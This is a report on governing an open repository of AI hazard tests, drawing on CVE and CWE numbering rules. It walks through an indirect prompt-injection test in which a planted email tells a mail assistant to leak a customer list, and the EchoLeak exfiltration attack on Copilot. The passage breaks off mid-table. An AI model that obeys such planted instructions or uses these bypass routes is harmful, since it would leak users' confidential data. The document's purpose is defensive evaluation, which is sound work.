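# Running an open repository of AI hazard tests: lessons from CVE and CWE

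## What a hazard test is, and what CVE and CWE do

An open repository of AI hazard tests is a shared collection of tests that check whether AI systems behave harmfully. Researchers, companies and volunteers submit the tests. Maintainers decide which ones to accept and maintain the records, and developers or outside evaluators run the collection on AI systems and report the scores. Open contribution widens coverage, since no single team will think of every way an AI system can do damage. It also brings in tests that don't work, duplicate one another or contain material useful to attackers. Because the collection keeps changing, scores from different years may not be comparable.

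Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) has given each publicly disclosed software vulnerability its own number. A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts the mistakes behind vulnerabilities into types. Both programmes have had to decide who may add an entry, what counts as a duplicate and who pays for the work, and a repository of AI hazard tests has to decide the same things.

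### The parts of a hazard test

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads and sends email. An outsider sends in a message containing an instruction for the assistant to forward the company's customer list to an outside address. An employee then asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant passes the test if it summarises the mail without forwarding the list, and fails if it follows the instruction. In this kind of attack, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the assistant will read rather than addressing the assistant directly.

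To turn that story into a test, someone has to specify five things. The input is the employee's request and the exact wording of the planted message. The environment is a simulated mailbox containing a customer list and some ordinary mail, with a send function that works inside the simulation. The grader is the person, program or AI model that decides whether a response passes; here a short program could search the outgoing mail for entries from the list. The pass rule, such as "no forwarded list in twenty runs", turns the grader's verdicts into a result. The settings are everything else that could affect the result: the version of the assistant, the developer's standing instructions to it, the tools it may use, and how much randomness goes into its answers.

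The number of runs matters more than it would for most software, because the same assistant can obey the planted line on one run and ignore it on the next. For this reason, CWE tells testers in its entry on prompt injection to run the same test case several times. It also tells them to test again whenever the model or its weights change. A report that an assistant "passed the email test" means very little without the number of runs. An assistant that obeys the planted line one time in twenty will pass a single run 95% of the time. Twenty independent runs have a 64% chance of catching the failure, and it takes 59 runs to raise that chance above 95%.

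### Tests, incidents and flaw reports

An incident is harm that has happened, such as an assistant at a real firm sending out its customer list. A flaw report describes a fault found in one system, whether or not it harmed anyone. A hazard test provides information about a system only after somebody runs it on that system.

Usage in the field is looser than this. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on reporting attacks against AI, adopts the security profession's definition of an incident, which includes events that only might have compromised a system. AI policy bodies tend to define incidents by harm and do not require an attacker. "Flaw" has a more useful definition. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses it for unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope set by a model's designers, and adds that one wrong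 answer is seldom a flaw. For example, people expect a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report becomes valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way round the filter. The paper also allows for failures that a developer cannot accept even once, which for most companies would surely include a leaked customer list.

Existing public collections differ in which of these things they hold. The AI Incident Database gathers incidents, largely from press reports and research papers. Bieringer and colleagues report that it had over 1,000 entries in June 2025. Inspect Evals, which the UK's AI Security Institute helped to set up, is an open collection of ready-to-run AI evaluations, many from outside contributors. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chat systems on their answers to hazardous prompts and keeps its official prompts hidden.

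The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) holds flaw reports, and of the four it is the most like CVE. The OECD's *AI Vulnerability Database*, a catalogue page from about 2023, describes a taxonomy covering security, ethics and performance, which auditors can browse by type of harm and developers by stage of development. The database has two kinds of entry. A "vulnerability" is a general failure, such as gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased, and a "report" is one documented occurrence of it. The gender bias entry has two reports, which measure the bias in different contexts with different metrics and datasets. AVID therefore stores test results, along with references to the tests that produced them. It is small, with 53 entries in the same June 2025 count.

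### One vulnerability, from discovery to enriched record

In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs found a real vulnerability much like the one in the email example. An outsider could email hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and get confidential data back without the user clicking on anything. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper named after the attack, the email got past Microsoft's prompt-injection filter and the step that strips out links, then sent the data out through a Microsoft web domain that Copilot's security policy already allowed. Aim Labs told Microsoft privately, Microsoft fixed the flaw before it became public, and no one found signs that attackers had used it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open whether Copilot failed to recognise the hidden commands as hostile or recognised them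 and complied anyway.

The number CVE-2025-32711 comes from CVE, which aims to keep one record for each vulnerability so that professionals can be sure they are discussing the same issue (CVE Program, *About CVE*). The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, and must give the type or cause of the fault if the record's author can determine it. The rules forbid rejecting a case solely because the product uses AI, but they advise against numbering anything that has no security impact. A leaked customer list clearly has a security impact, but dangerous medical advice from an AI assistant generally does not, so many of the hazards that a test repository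 would cover fall outside CVE.

Most CVE numbers are assigned outside the programme's own offices. A numbering authority, or CNA, is an organisation that may assign CVE numbers and publish records within an agreed scope. Many software companies number the faults in their own products, as Microsoft did here. The copy of the record at GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, shows that Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April 2025 and published the record on 11 June, the day the attack became public. The record's one-sentence description identifies the fault as command injection in Copilot that lets an attacker disclose information over a network. It does not include the attacker's email.

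The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), picks up each new CVE record, typically within an hour. Its analysts then "enrich" the record. According to NVD, they read and label the references, then add a severity score, a weakness type and a standard product name. The product name lets a company's software match the record against what the company has installed. The change history on a mirror page, *CVE-2025-32711*, shows that the product name for Copilot was added on 10 July 2025, a month after publication. NIST used to aim to enrich every record, but since April 2026 it has given priority to those that meet certain criteria, because it was receiving more submissions than its staff could handle (NIST, 2026).

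The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a 0-to-10 scale owned by FIRST, a non-profit association of security response teams. The scorer answers fixed questions about the vulnerability, and a formula calculates the score from the answers. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that the score "is not a measure of risk". It describes how bad the vulnerability is but leaves out how likely anyone is to exploit it in a given company.

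Copilot's record has two severity scores, 9.3 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from NVD. Both scorers agreed that the attack works over a network, is easy, needs no account or user action, and exposes a great deal of confidential data. The scores differ because of two judgement calls. Microsoft judged that the damage reached beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could alter some data, while NVD made neither judgement. In version 3.1 of the formula, ease of attack contributes 3.887 to both totals. Impact contributes 4.717 for Microsoft and 3.595 for NVD, and the wider reach multiplies Microsoft's total by 1.08. The results are 9.29 and 7.48, which the formula rounds up to the next tenth.

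CWE supplies the weakness type. A weakness is a kind of mistake, and a vulnerability is a case of it in a particular product. Version 5.0 of CWE contains 956 weaknesses, according to its *News & Events* (2026). Copilot's record first pointed to CWE-77, command injection, but changed in February 2026 to CWE-74, a broader injection type. CWE has had a dedicated entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, since November 2024. But as of January 2026, a year after Aim Labs found the Copilot attack, that entry included a caution that attacks arriving through third-party material, as in the email example, might need a different entry.

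### Quality and comparability

A hazard test is good if it measures the hazard it is meant to measure and its grader scores correctly. Either condition can fail on its own. Suppose a contributor writes a version of the email test in which the mailbox has no send function. Every assistant passes because none can send email, so the test measures nothing even though the grader makes no errors. Or suppose the mailbox works, but the grader looks for the words "customer list" anywhere in outgoing mail. An assistant that spots the attack and writes to its owner, "this message asked me to forward the customer list", fails even though it responded correctly.

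Grader errors distort results most when real failures are rare. If an assistant forwards the list in 2 of 100 runs, and the grader catches both but also marks 5% of the clean runs as failures, the reported failure rate is about 7%. More than two thirds of those reported failures are grader errors.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions. They object that these proportions are used as a proxy for real harm without anyone having checked the link, so halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm people suffer. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels. The Copilot scores may raise doubts about CVSS, but AI testing has no comparable common scale for severity.

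Two scores are comparable if a difference between them reflects the systems and not the tests. This requires the same tests, graders and settings for both. A repository can meet this requirement by issuing releases, which are frozen, numbered sets of all three. Without releases, a system's score can change even if everybody behaves well. Say a collection has 100 tests and an assistant passes 90. The email test is one of its failures. Contributors then add 50 rewordings of that test, and the assistant fails them all. Its score drops from 90% to 60%, although the assistant hasn't changed and each new test might be sound on its own.

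Open contribution makes both properties harder to maintain. Contributors differ in skill, they seldom know what others have already submitted, and some will have a stake in the result, as when a vendor submits tests that its own product passes. The two properties also conflict. When a maintainer fixes the grader that penalized the vigilant assistant, the test improves, but earlier scores are no longer comparable with new ones.

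### A record and a measuring instrument

CVE doesn't have that last problem, because a CVE record states a fact about a product. When Copilot's record moved from one weakness type to another, the vulnerability stayed the same and readers got a better description of it. A duplicate CVE record wastes people's time but doesn't make any product more or less vulnerable. Hazard tests, however, are used to take measurements, so editing or duplicating them changes the results.

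Publishing a test can also make its results misleading, whereas the record of Copilot's fault stays true however many people read it. If a repository publishes the email test, including the planted message, the text may end up in the training data for the next generation of models. A model may then learn to refuse that particular message while remaining open to the same trick in other words. This is called contamination, and Yu and colleagues list it among the familiar machine learning problems that safety benchmarks should treat as safety concerns. A developer could get the same effect by filtering for the published phrase. Either way, the score rises but the customer list is no safer. A repository can't avoid this by publishing only a description, as Microsoft did with its one sentence, because whoever runs the test needs the attack itself.

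Bieringer and colleagues argue that applying existing reporting methods to attacks on AI is "doomed to fail". One reason is that companies keep models and training data secret, so outsiders cannot easily verify a report. Another is that the weaknesses of AI systems are mostly independent of any one model, whereas a CVE record has to attach to a product. Both are objections to keeping records, and the second does not apply to a collection of tests. An attack that works on many models is very useful as a test because evaluators can run it on all of them.

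The secrecy objection does carry over. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a hosted model usually cannot see which version they are using and cannot reproduce a fault once the vendor has changed something. Copilot's record has a dash in place of a version number. A test score for a hosted assistant has the same gap unless the evaluator records the date and whatever version details the vendor will give.

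Under CVE's rules, a numbering authority must reject a number it has assigned unless somebody makes the vulnerability public. This suits a programme meant to tell people about faults. A test repository that copied the rule would publish every test it accepted, and each test could start to lose its value as a measurement from the day it was numbered.

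## Who may admit and number tests

CVE divides the review of submissions among numbering authorities, each of which decides whether a flaw within its scope is real. It had 502 of these authorities by the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). They include software suppliers such as Microsoft, open-source foundations, national response teams, bug-bounty firms and security researchers. A repository of hazard tests must also decide who admits tests, and CVE's division of the work is partly worth copying.

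### How a flaw gets its number

CVE's current rules, version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. Under them, an organisation that wants to become a numbering authority first writes a scope definition, which sets out the vulnerabilities it will number. One of the CVE Program's examples is "Supplier X's products only". A research group would usually claim whatever it discovers, except in products within someone else's scope. The applicant's Root, the organisation that will oversee it and hear disputes, has to approve the scope. The programme's Secretariat then gives final approval, and the scope goes on a public list. MITRE, the US non-profit that runs CVE, is both the Secretariat and a top-level Root. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is also a top-level Root. An authority may not number anything outside its scope. If the Roots can't settle a dispute over scope,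 the CVE Board decides.

Scopes determine who gets the first opportunity to assign a number, which CVE calls the right of first refusal. Suppose a researcher finds that an outsider can trick a mail assistant into leaking a customer list, and the assistant's maker is a numbering authority. The maker will normally have the most appropriate scope, so it must get the first opportunity.

If the flaw is already public, the right expires quickly. If the researcher publishes at noon on Monday and asks the maker for a number at the same time, the maker has 72 hours, until noon on Thursday. If the maker refuses or doesn't respond, a Root must judge whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must direct another authority to assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal, which is noon on Sunday if the Root learns of it immediately. The maker can therefore delay a number by about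 six days, but can't block one if the Root decides the flaw is a vulnerability.

This deadline applies only once a flaw is public, so much of an outsider's leverage comes from being able to publish. While the flaw is private, the maker only has to reply "in a timely manner". If the maker accepts that the flaw is a vulnerability but won't number it, the researcher can turn to the authority of last resort. If the maker denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to open a formal dispute.

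An authority also has 72 hours to publish the record after making one of its numbers public. If it misses that limit, its Root may hand the job to the authority of last resort. If two authorities both have a claim to number a flaw and can't agree, the lowest organisation above both of them decides. A supplier that notices a flaw in another maker's library must give that maker the first chance to number it, provided the maker is a numbering authority.

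Many software products have no numbering authority of their own. MITRE, the authority of last resort for its branch of the programme, handles flaws in these products, as well as cases where a supplier refused to assign a number and lost a dispute over it. Anyone can apply, but they must identify what the flaw affects, categorise it and express a good-faith belief that it is valid and new. MITRE notes that some discoverers prefer to apply to it because it is neutral and has no commercial interests. Most of the flaws it receives are in software with limited distribution, so it tries to cover many flaws rather than add detail to each record.

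### Suppliers as judges of their own flaws

Federation lets CVE handle a volume that would be too much for a single office. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Jerry Gamblin, an engineer, counted an average of 174 new records a day in early 2026, up from 132 a year before. Split evenly among 502 authorities, that is about one record per authority every three days, although the real split is surely uneven. Suppliers also know which versions contain the faulty code and whether two reports have the same cause, while outsiders have to guess. They can time a record to appear with or after the fix, as Microsoft did with the Copilot flaw.

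The drawback is that the organisation with the most to lose from a record often decides first whether to create one. It can refuse, stall, or write a description too bland to cause concern. The rules have to account for this, even though suppliers don't always behave this way. Microsoft, for example, rated its own Copilot flaw as more severe than NVD did.

CVE's rules favor assigning a number over refusing one. Other authorities should accept a supplier's finding that a vulnerability exists, but there is no matching rule for a supplier's denial. An authority that can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign a number. The August 2026 rules added a requirement that suppliers offer some way to request a number without terms restricting assignment or publication. A supplier that doesn't effectively gives up its right of first refusal. Without this rule, a company could make reporters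 accept confidentiality terms and then use its priority to suppress their reports. A Root must review an authority that commits serious or repeated breaches, and the Board may revoke the authority's status.

These measures probably work best against a supplier that delays acting on a flaw that is already public. They look weaker against a supplier with a "bug bar", meaning that it numbers only flaws above some level of risk. MITRE describes overridden refusals as common among such suppliers, but once MITRE takes over a refused case, it joins the general queue and gets no more resources than any other request.

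At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, Daniel Larson of CISA said that queues were growing at the authorities of last resort, and that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects where nobody is clearly responsible. He also said that these authorities depend on suppliers for product expertise, and that overloaded suppliers may not confirm findings in time. This limits the authorities' independence, because an authority that overrules a supplier may still need that supplier's help to understand the flaw. MITRE's account of its work includes no count of the refusals it has overridden, which would be the best evidence of whether the safeguards work.

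Before the 2026 surge, a working group of researchers was piloting a "dibs" approach to number public flaws faster, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* for October 2025.

### The pilot for frontier AI companies

In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on vulnerability response, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in CVE. An official at the EU's cybersecurity agency named Anthropic as a possible numbering authority. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* gives such companies a way to join. Its premise is that their models may find vulnerabilities faster and more widely than CVE's existing processes were designed to handle.

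The role on offer is narrow, since the AI company comes last in the order of claims:

- If the product's supplier is a numbering authority, or appears on the public list under one, the AI company may not assign a number.
- If the product's security policy names some other authority, the company must work with that authority unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
- If the supplier is not a numbering authority, the company must tell it that it may choose any authority it likes. The company can assign a number and publish the record itself after 72 hours if no other authority has done so.

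The company must also supply reproducible evidence, have a human validate each finding, and check for duplicates. It must notify suppliers or maintainers before going public and, where feasible, propose a fix. It must not number a flaw that arises only in unsupported installations or has no meaningful relevance to real-world security. That limit is stricter than the ordinary rule, under which doubtful cases get a number. This seems right for a company that can generate findings in bulk and benefits commercially from a high count, since each record advertises its model. The pilot runs for six months, and the programme will then review it and may extend, change or end it.

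Its weak point is the 72-hour limit. A large supplier can answer in three days, but a volunteer who maintains a library at weekends may not have read the email by then. At the July forum, Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation described the heavy burden that AI-found vulnerabilities already place on projects with little money or staff. The duty to notify maintainers before disclosure helps, but it doesn't guarantee them more time.

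On 19 August 2026, the CVE Board discussed how the community perceived the pilot's purpose and terminology, and reaffirmed that the pilot operates within existing rules and scopes, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). Members also asked for a small group to review scope, duplicate handling and credit, and to recommend changes or confirm that none are needed.

The minutes don't explain the worry about credit, but duplicate findings could cause it. Ken Williams of Broadcom, a Board member, had told the July forum that companies sometimes find a flaw themselves and then receive a report of it from outside months later. If several AI companies run similar models over the same code, they will also find the same flaws as each other, and each will want to be named as the finder. CVE's rules do little to settle this, because they keep finders' names out of the description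 and make the credit field optional.

### Inspect Evals becomes a register

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a set of examples for Inspect, a software framework for running AI evaluations. Central maintainers reviewed contributors' code and merged it into one shared package. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* gives priority to evaluations from major AI laboratories, credible academic groups and well-known safety organisations. An evaluation should have existing results on at least one frontier model, so that maintainers can check whether the new implementation gives similar numbers. Maintainers generally don't accept evaluations that individuals designed alone, without outside publication or adoption.

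The maintainers also recruited volunteer engineers. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes five-week cohorts in which one project manager oversaw five to ten of them. Each volunteer wrote a development plan for the manager and a peer to review, then drafted the code for another round of review. By May 2026 the collection had passed 120 evaluations, an average of about five a month since it began.

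Despite this care, some users still distrusted the evaluations. *inspect evals*, the maintainers' funding request on Manifund, summarises feedback they collected in September 2025 from eight staff at the British and American governments' AI institutes. The staff reported that some evaluations crashed and others failed silently, for instance because of badly configured tools. Users who distrusted the implementations ran their own quality checks, repeating work that others had already done.

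On 8 May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Its *About the Register* attributes the decision to two conflicts. Evaluations need stable software versions so that their results can be reproduced, but evaluations that share a package can need incompatible versions. Users want reliable evaluations, but checking every submission thoroughly discourages contributors and can't keep up with growth. The maintainers cite an earlier project, Helm's collection of installation packages, which outgrew a single codebase and moved to outside repositories with a central index.

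A contributor now keeps the evaluation in their own public repository and submits a short file pointing to one exact version of it. The entry requirements are mostly technical. The code must install in a standard way, use Inspect, define its tasks in Inspect's format and fix the versions of any outside material. Automated checks confirm that the repository and version exist and that the name is not taken. For new entries and significant changes, Inspect Evals also has the AI model Claude check that the tasks look runnable, that the description matches the code, and that the code does nothing malicious, such as stealing passwords. A maintainer can override Claude's objections.

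Tests no longer have to follow the advice on validity and scoring to be admitted, and most quality checks only inform users. So this register could admit the broken mail test that has no send function.

Control over the old code has meanwhile tightened. In May the project still welcomed bug fixes from anyone, according to its contribution guide. By 25 September, the software package's description, Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), included a notice that the project accepts proposed code changes only from pre-approved contributors. Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, includes the same notice. Everyone else can report a problem and upload logs that demonstrate it, which the maintainers review. The notice gives no reason for the limit and doesn't specify whether it covers new register entries, which are proposed in the same way as code changes,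 according to the register's guide.

So Inspect Evals now lists almost anything that runs but lets few people change the code it maintains itself. This is sensible because a careless change to an established evaluation can alter results for everyone who already relies on it, while a careless listing mostly harms those who choose to run the listed evaluation.

### Three designs for hazard tests

Central editing makes most sense for tests that feed an official score. A small group can apply one standard to every grader and pass rule, and notice when a new test would upset the balance of the whole set. But the set grows slowly, and a small group notices fewer hazards. If the editors preferred well-known sources, a nurse who noticed that assistants give dangerous advice about insulin would struggle to get a test accepted, even if it were the best test of that hazard.

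Federated authorities could admit the nurse's test because they would have someone competent to judge it. A hospital network might take responsibility for tests of medical advice, a fraud-prevention body for tests of scams, and a university group for prompts in a language the central staff can't read. Their scopes could not follow products, as most suppliers' scopes do in CVE, because one test can apply to many products. The mail test, for example, runs on any assistant that reads email. Scopes would have to follow hazards, languages or settings, which overlap far more than products do. The mail test belongs under both privacy and security, and a Root would often have to decide which authority should handle such a test.

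Uneven standards would also do more damage in a test repository than they do in CVE. If one supplier writes thin CVE records, readers learn less about that supplier's flaws. But if the medical authority uses strict graders and the fraud authority lenient ones, an assistant will appear to do worse on medical tests than on fraud tests, even if only the graders differ. A federation of test authorities would need common grading rules from the start, and someone to check that the authorities follow them.

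An open register's main strengths are speed and breadth. When a new kind of attack appears, its discoverer can list a test the same day, and evaluators can decide for themselves whether to use it. Authors keep control of their work and do most of the maintenance. Combining the results is a problem, though, because a score across the whole register depends on whatever people happened to submit, including broken tests and many rewordings of the same test. The register also depends on outside repositories staying online, and a reference to an exact version stops working if the owner deletes that version.

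A repository doesn't have to choose just one of these, because numbering a test and admitting it to a scored release can be separate decisions. In CVE they are nearly the same decision, because assigning a number implies that the flaw is real. A test's number could show only that the test exists, who wrote it and where to find it. An open register could assign such numbers freely, and a small group of editors, advised by specialist authorities, would then decide which numbered tests count towards official scores. Some users would still mistake a number for an endorsement, so the register would have to display each test's status prominently.

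### Should a developer have first refusal over tests of its own models?

The argument for letting developers admit and number tests of their own systems draws on CVE. It justifies asking for a developer's opinion, but not letting the developer decide. A developer knows how its system is set up and may see at once that a failure comes from a faulty grader or an unrealistic environment. It can also fix a dangerous behaviour before the attack circulates.

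One obstacle is that no one has an obvious first claim to most hazard tests. If the company whose assistant first failed the mail test had the right of first refusal, it could keep out a test that its rivals would fail too. Giving every affected developer that right would let any of them delay the test.

Refusals would also distort scores, and this would be hard to see from outside. Suppose a model fails 10 of 100 proposed tests, for a score of 90%. If its developer can keep out five of the ten, the model passes 90 of 95 and scores nearly 95%. The developer could have offered a plausible technical objection to each of the five. In CVE, a researcher facing a refusal can publish the flaw and start the 72-hour clock, but publishing a hidden test would spoil it.

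The most serious problem is early notice, which gives a developer the exact wording of a test before its first official run. Early notice of a vulnerability is usually helpful because the supplier has time to repair it. But if a developer's staff routinely add a test example to their safety training data, they contaminate the test before anyone has used it, even if they don't intend to cheat.

Giving developers a right to comment would keep most of the benefit. The repository would run the test, record the result, and only then send the developer the transcripts in which its model failed. The developer would have a fixed period to argue that the grader erred or that the behaviour was intended, and people with no model in the comparison would decide. As in CVE, the process would continue if the developer did not reply. When a test is built around one company's product, such as an attack that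 relies on a web domain that only Copilot trusts, the developer's evidence deserves more weight, but a veto still isn't justified.

Sometimes a test will expose a fault that is putting users at risk right now. Whoever finds it should report it to the developer immediately through the ordinary channel for flaw reports, even though this may spoil that version of the test. The repository's maintainers can write another version, but they can't undo harm to users such as a leak of their data.

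## Checking a test before it counts

A repository that numbers every submission still has to decide which tests count towards official scores. Before the email test counts, a reviewer should check whether it measures its stated hazard, whether it runs, whether repeated runs give consistent results, whether the grader is right, and whether the results distinguish safer assistants from less safe ones. CVE is little help here because its authorities are supposed to number doubtful cases rather than hold them back.

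### Does it measure the hazard?

An assistant can pass the email test for reasons unrelated to safety. It might crash before opening the message, or refuse to handle mail at all. If the pass rule is only "no forwarded list in twenty runs", an assistant that does either every time gets a perfect score.

Published benchmarks have had this fault. τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents, counted empty responses as successes, according to a July 2025 paper on agent benchmarks quoted in a comment on the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. The email test can avoid this by recording three outcomes: the assistant summarised the mail and kept the list private, it forwarded the list, or it did neither. Only the first is a pass. If an assistant does neither on most runs, evaluators have learned little about its safety.

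A contributor should also state what the test leaves out. The email test covers one planted message in one mailbox, so it can't show how an assistant would handle an attacker who builds trust over several messages. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 72 specified which risks they covered.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave the test cases in *SkillSafetyBench* an unusually full review. In these cases, which resemble the email attack, an agent carries out an innocent request after somebody has tampered with its "skills" (packaged instructions, scripts and reference files that it loads for a job) or with the files around them. Each of the 155 cases includes a program that searches the agent's output and records for signs of the intended harm. Three experts independently reviewed every case on six points: whether the original task was still intact, whether the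 attack fitted the stated threat, whether it was realistic and relevant to safety, whether it was in the right category, and how precise and how complete the checking program was. The team rechecked any case with low scores or disagreement, and revised it if necessary.

Two AI models, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.1, also judged the cases. On whether the program looks for the harm that the case describes, Kimi passed 87.1% of cases and GLM 95.5%, which works out to 20 rejections by Kimi and 7 by GLM. The models agreed on 91.6% of cases and disagreed on 13, which is possible only if Kimi also rejected all seven cases that GLM rejected. A person should probably look at those seven again. Both models also took the benchmark as agents, and they fell for the attacks more often than any other model. A model that overlooks a planted instruction as an agent may be a poor judge of how well somebody has hidden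 one.

### Does it run?

A broken tool usually lowers scores in a test of ability, which gives developers a reason to complain, but it tends to raise scores in a hazard test, as the missing send function does in the broken email test.

Inspect Evals asks contributors to run changed evaluations end to end on a few samples, ten in its example, and to read the transcripts where that would help. According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), reviewers also read the logs to confirm that a leading model or a human can complete the task. For a hazard test, somebody also has to confirm that a model can fail it.

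A simple way to do this is to replace the assistant with two short scripts, one that always obeys the planted message and one that summarises the mail and ignores the message. The test must fail the first script and pass the second. This would immediately expose the missing send function. If the second script also wrote to its owner about the attack, it would expose the grader that looks for the words "customer list". Jin and colleagues checked that attacks worked on strong agents in each of their six risk areas, but did not require an attack to work in every case. If no agent fails a particular case, the agents may have resisted the attack or the case may be broken, and running the first script would show which.

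Tests that once ran can also stop working. Changes to websites broke the grading in OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that use computers, and made agents look 28% worse than they were on one group of tasks, according to the paper quoted under the forum post. Epoch AI's results page *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 of 500 programming problems that Epoch has validated on its own infrastructure. A repository therefore has to repeat the script check before every release.

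### Do repeated runs agree?

An average score is uncertain for two reasons. The collection holds only some of the tests that people could have written, and any one test can give different results on different runs. With n tests and K runs of each, the variance of the average is

(V + W/K) / n

where V is the variance between the tests' long-run failure rates and W is the average variance between runs of the same test. Abbas and colleagues estimate both quantities by running 100 random samples ten times each. They then choose a K large enough to make W/K much smaller than V.

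Suppose an assistant fails half the tests 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. Then W is 0.09 and V is 0.16. The top line of the formula is 0.25 with one run per test, 0.169 with ten, and 0.161 with a hundred. Going from one run to ten removes about a third of the variance, but the next ninety runs remove almost none, so only adding more tests will reduce it much further.

This rule works for an average over many tests, but a single test of a rare and serious failure can still need dozens of runs.

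### What small samples miss

Before coding, Inspect Evals' volunteers submitted plans for review that set out each evaluation's scope, method, scoring and way of verifying the result. They then worked in pairs, checking each other's code on part of the data. Finally, if the results from leading models differed from the published reference results by more than 5%, somebody had to investigate. Differences this large were fairly common because the original authors tend to leave out details such as the randomness setting.

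Contributors were supposed to use the whole dataset when they could, but because of the cost they often ran a random subset, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise and may miss rare but important cases.

If a collection has 500 tests and a published failure rate of 50%, a 10% subset is 50 tests, and its measured failure rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the 5% limit means percentage points, a perfect copy of the original would fall outside it nearly half the time, and a faulty copy with a true failure rate of 40% would fall within it about one time in five.

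Rare faults are even easier to miss. If five of the 500 tests have broken mailboxes, a random 10% subset misses all five 59% of the time, and a 20% subset still misses them a third of the time. Abbas and colleagues suggest sampling by difficulty or type of task in future, which should help. For hazard tests, the two scripts help more because they don't call an AI model, so a repository can run them on all 500 tests and save its money for the checks that need a real assistant.

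Even a full run that matches the reference results shows only that the contributor copied the original faithfully. If the original grader was wrong, a good copy has the same error. A new hazard test has no reference results, so its grader needs a separate check.

### Correcting for a faulty grader

Suppose an assistant gives 2,000 responses, of which 100 (5%) are unsafe. The grader catches 90 of the unsafe responses (90%) and wrongly flags 95 of the 1,900 safe ones (5%). It therefore reports 185 failures, a rate of 9.25%, which is almost double the true rate. More than half of the flagged responses are safe.

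If the grader's error rates are known, a simple formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the corrected rate is (9.25% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The formula works only if the catch rate is higher than the false-alarm rate; otherwise the grader is no better than chance. Both rates must come from responses that people have labelled correctly and that resemble the ones under test. The result is also very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the tester believed this rate to be 4%, the formula would give a true rate of 6.1%, and at 6% it would give 3.9%. Estimating a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 labelled safe responses.

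The error rates must also hold for each system in a comparison. A second assistant might be truly unsafe 5% of the time but often warn its owner about the attack, leading the grader to wrongly flag 8% of its safe responses. Its reported rate would be 12.1%. If the tester corrected this using the first assistant's false-alarm rate, the result would be 8.4%, and the second assistant would look much more dangerous than the first, although it is equally safe and more helpful. Testers therefore need labelled responses from every system they compare. Even then, the formula corrects only the total and can't show which verdicts were wrong.

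Human labels contain errors too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests models against jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards), compared an automated grader with human labels and found 84 disagreements. Reviewers relabelled all 84 without seeing either verdict. They confirmed 58 of the grader's 74 apparent misses and 8 of its 10 apparent false alarms. In the other 18 cases, about one in five, they sided with the grader. The reviewers rechecked only the disagreements, so they could not find responses that the grader and the first labeller had both got wrong.

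### How often reviewed tests turn out to be wrong

Large audits of crowd-built benchmarks give some idea of how many errors get through expert review. The benchmarks below test ability, so their error rates don't carry over directly to hazard tests.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, worked with a consortium of those contributors and explain how they collected and reviewed the questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, and a question went to human reviewers only if leading AI models had failed to answer it correctly. The reviewers had graduate degrees but were not expected to verify each solution fully.

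Three groups have checked the answers in Humanity's Last Exam. The makers ran their own audits. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, checked the chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, and The Decoder, in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, report on that check. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*.

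OpenAI has audited two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the newer SWE-Bench Pro. In both, a model must fix or extend real software, and hidden tests check the result. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the first audit, and *Separating signal from noise* covers the second.

| Benchmark and auditor | Sample | What counted as a fault | Rate |
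|---|---|---|---|
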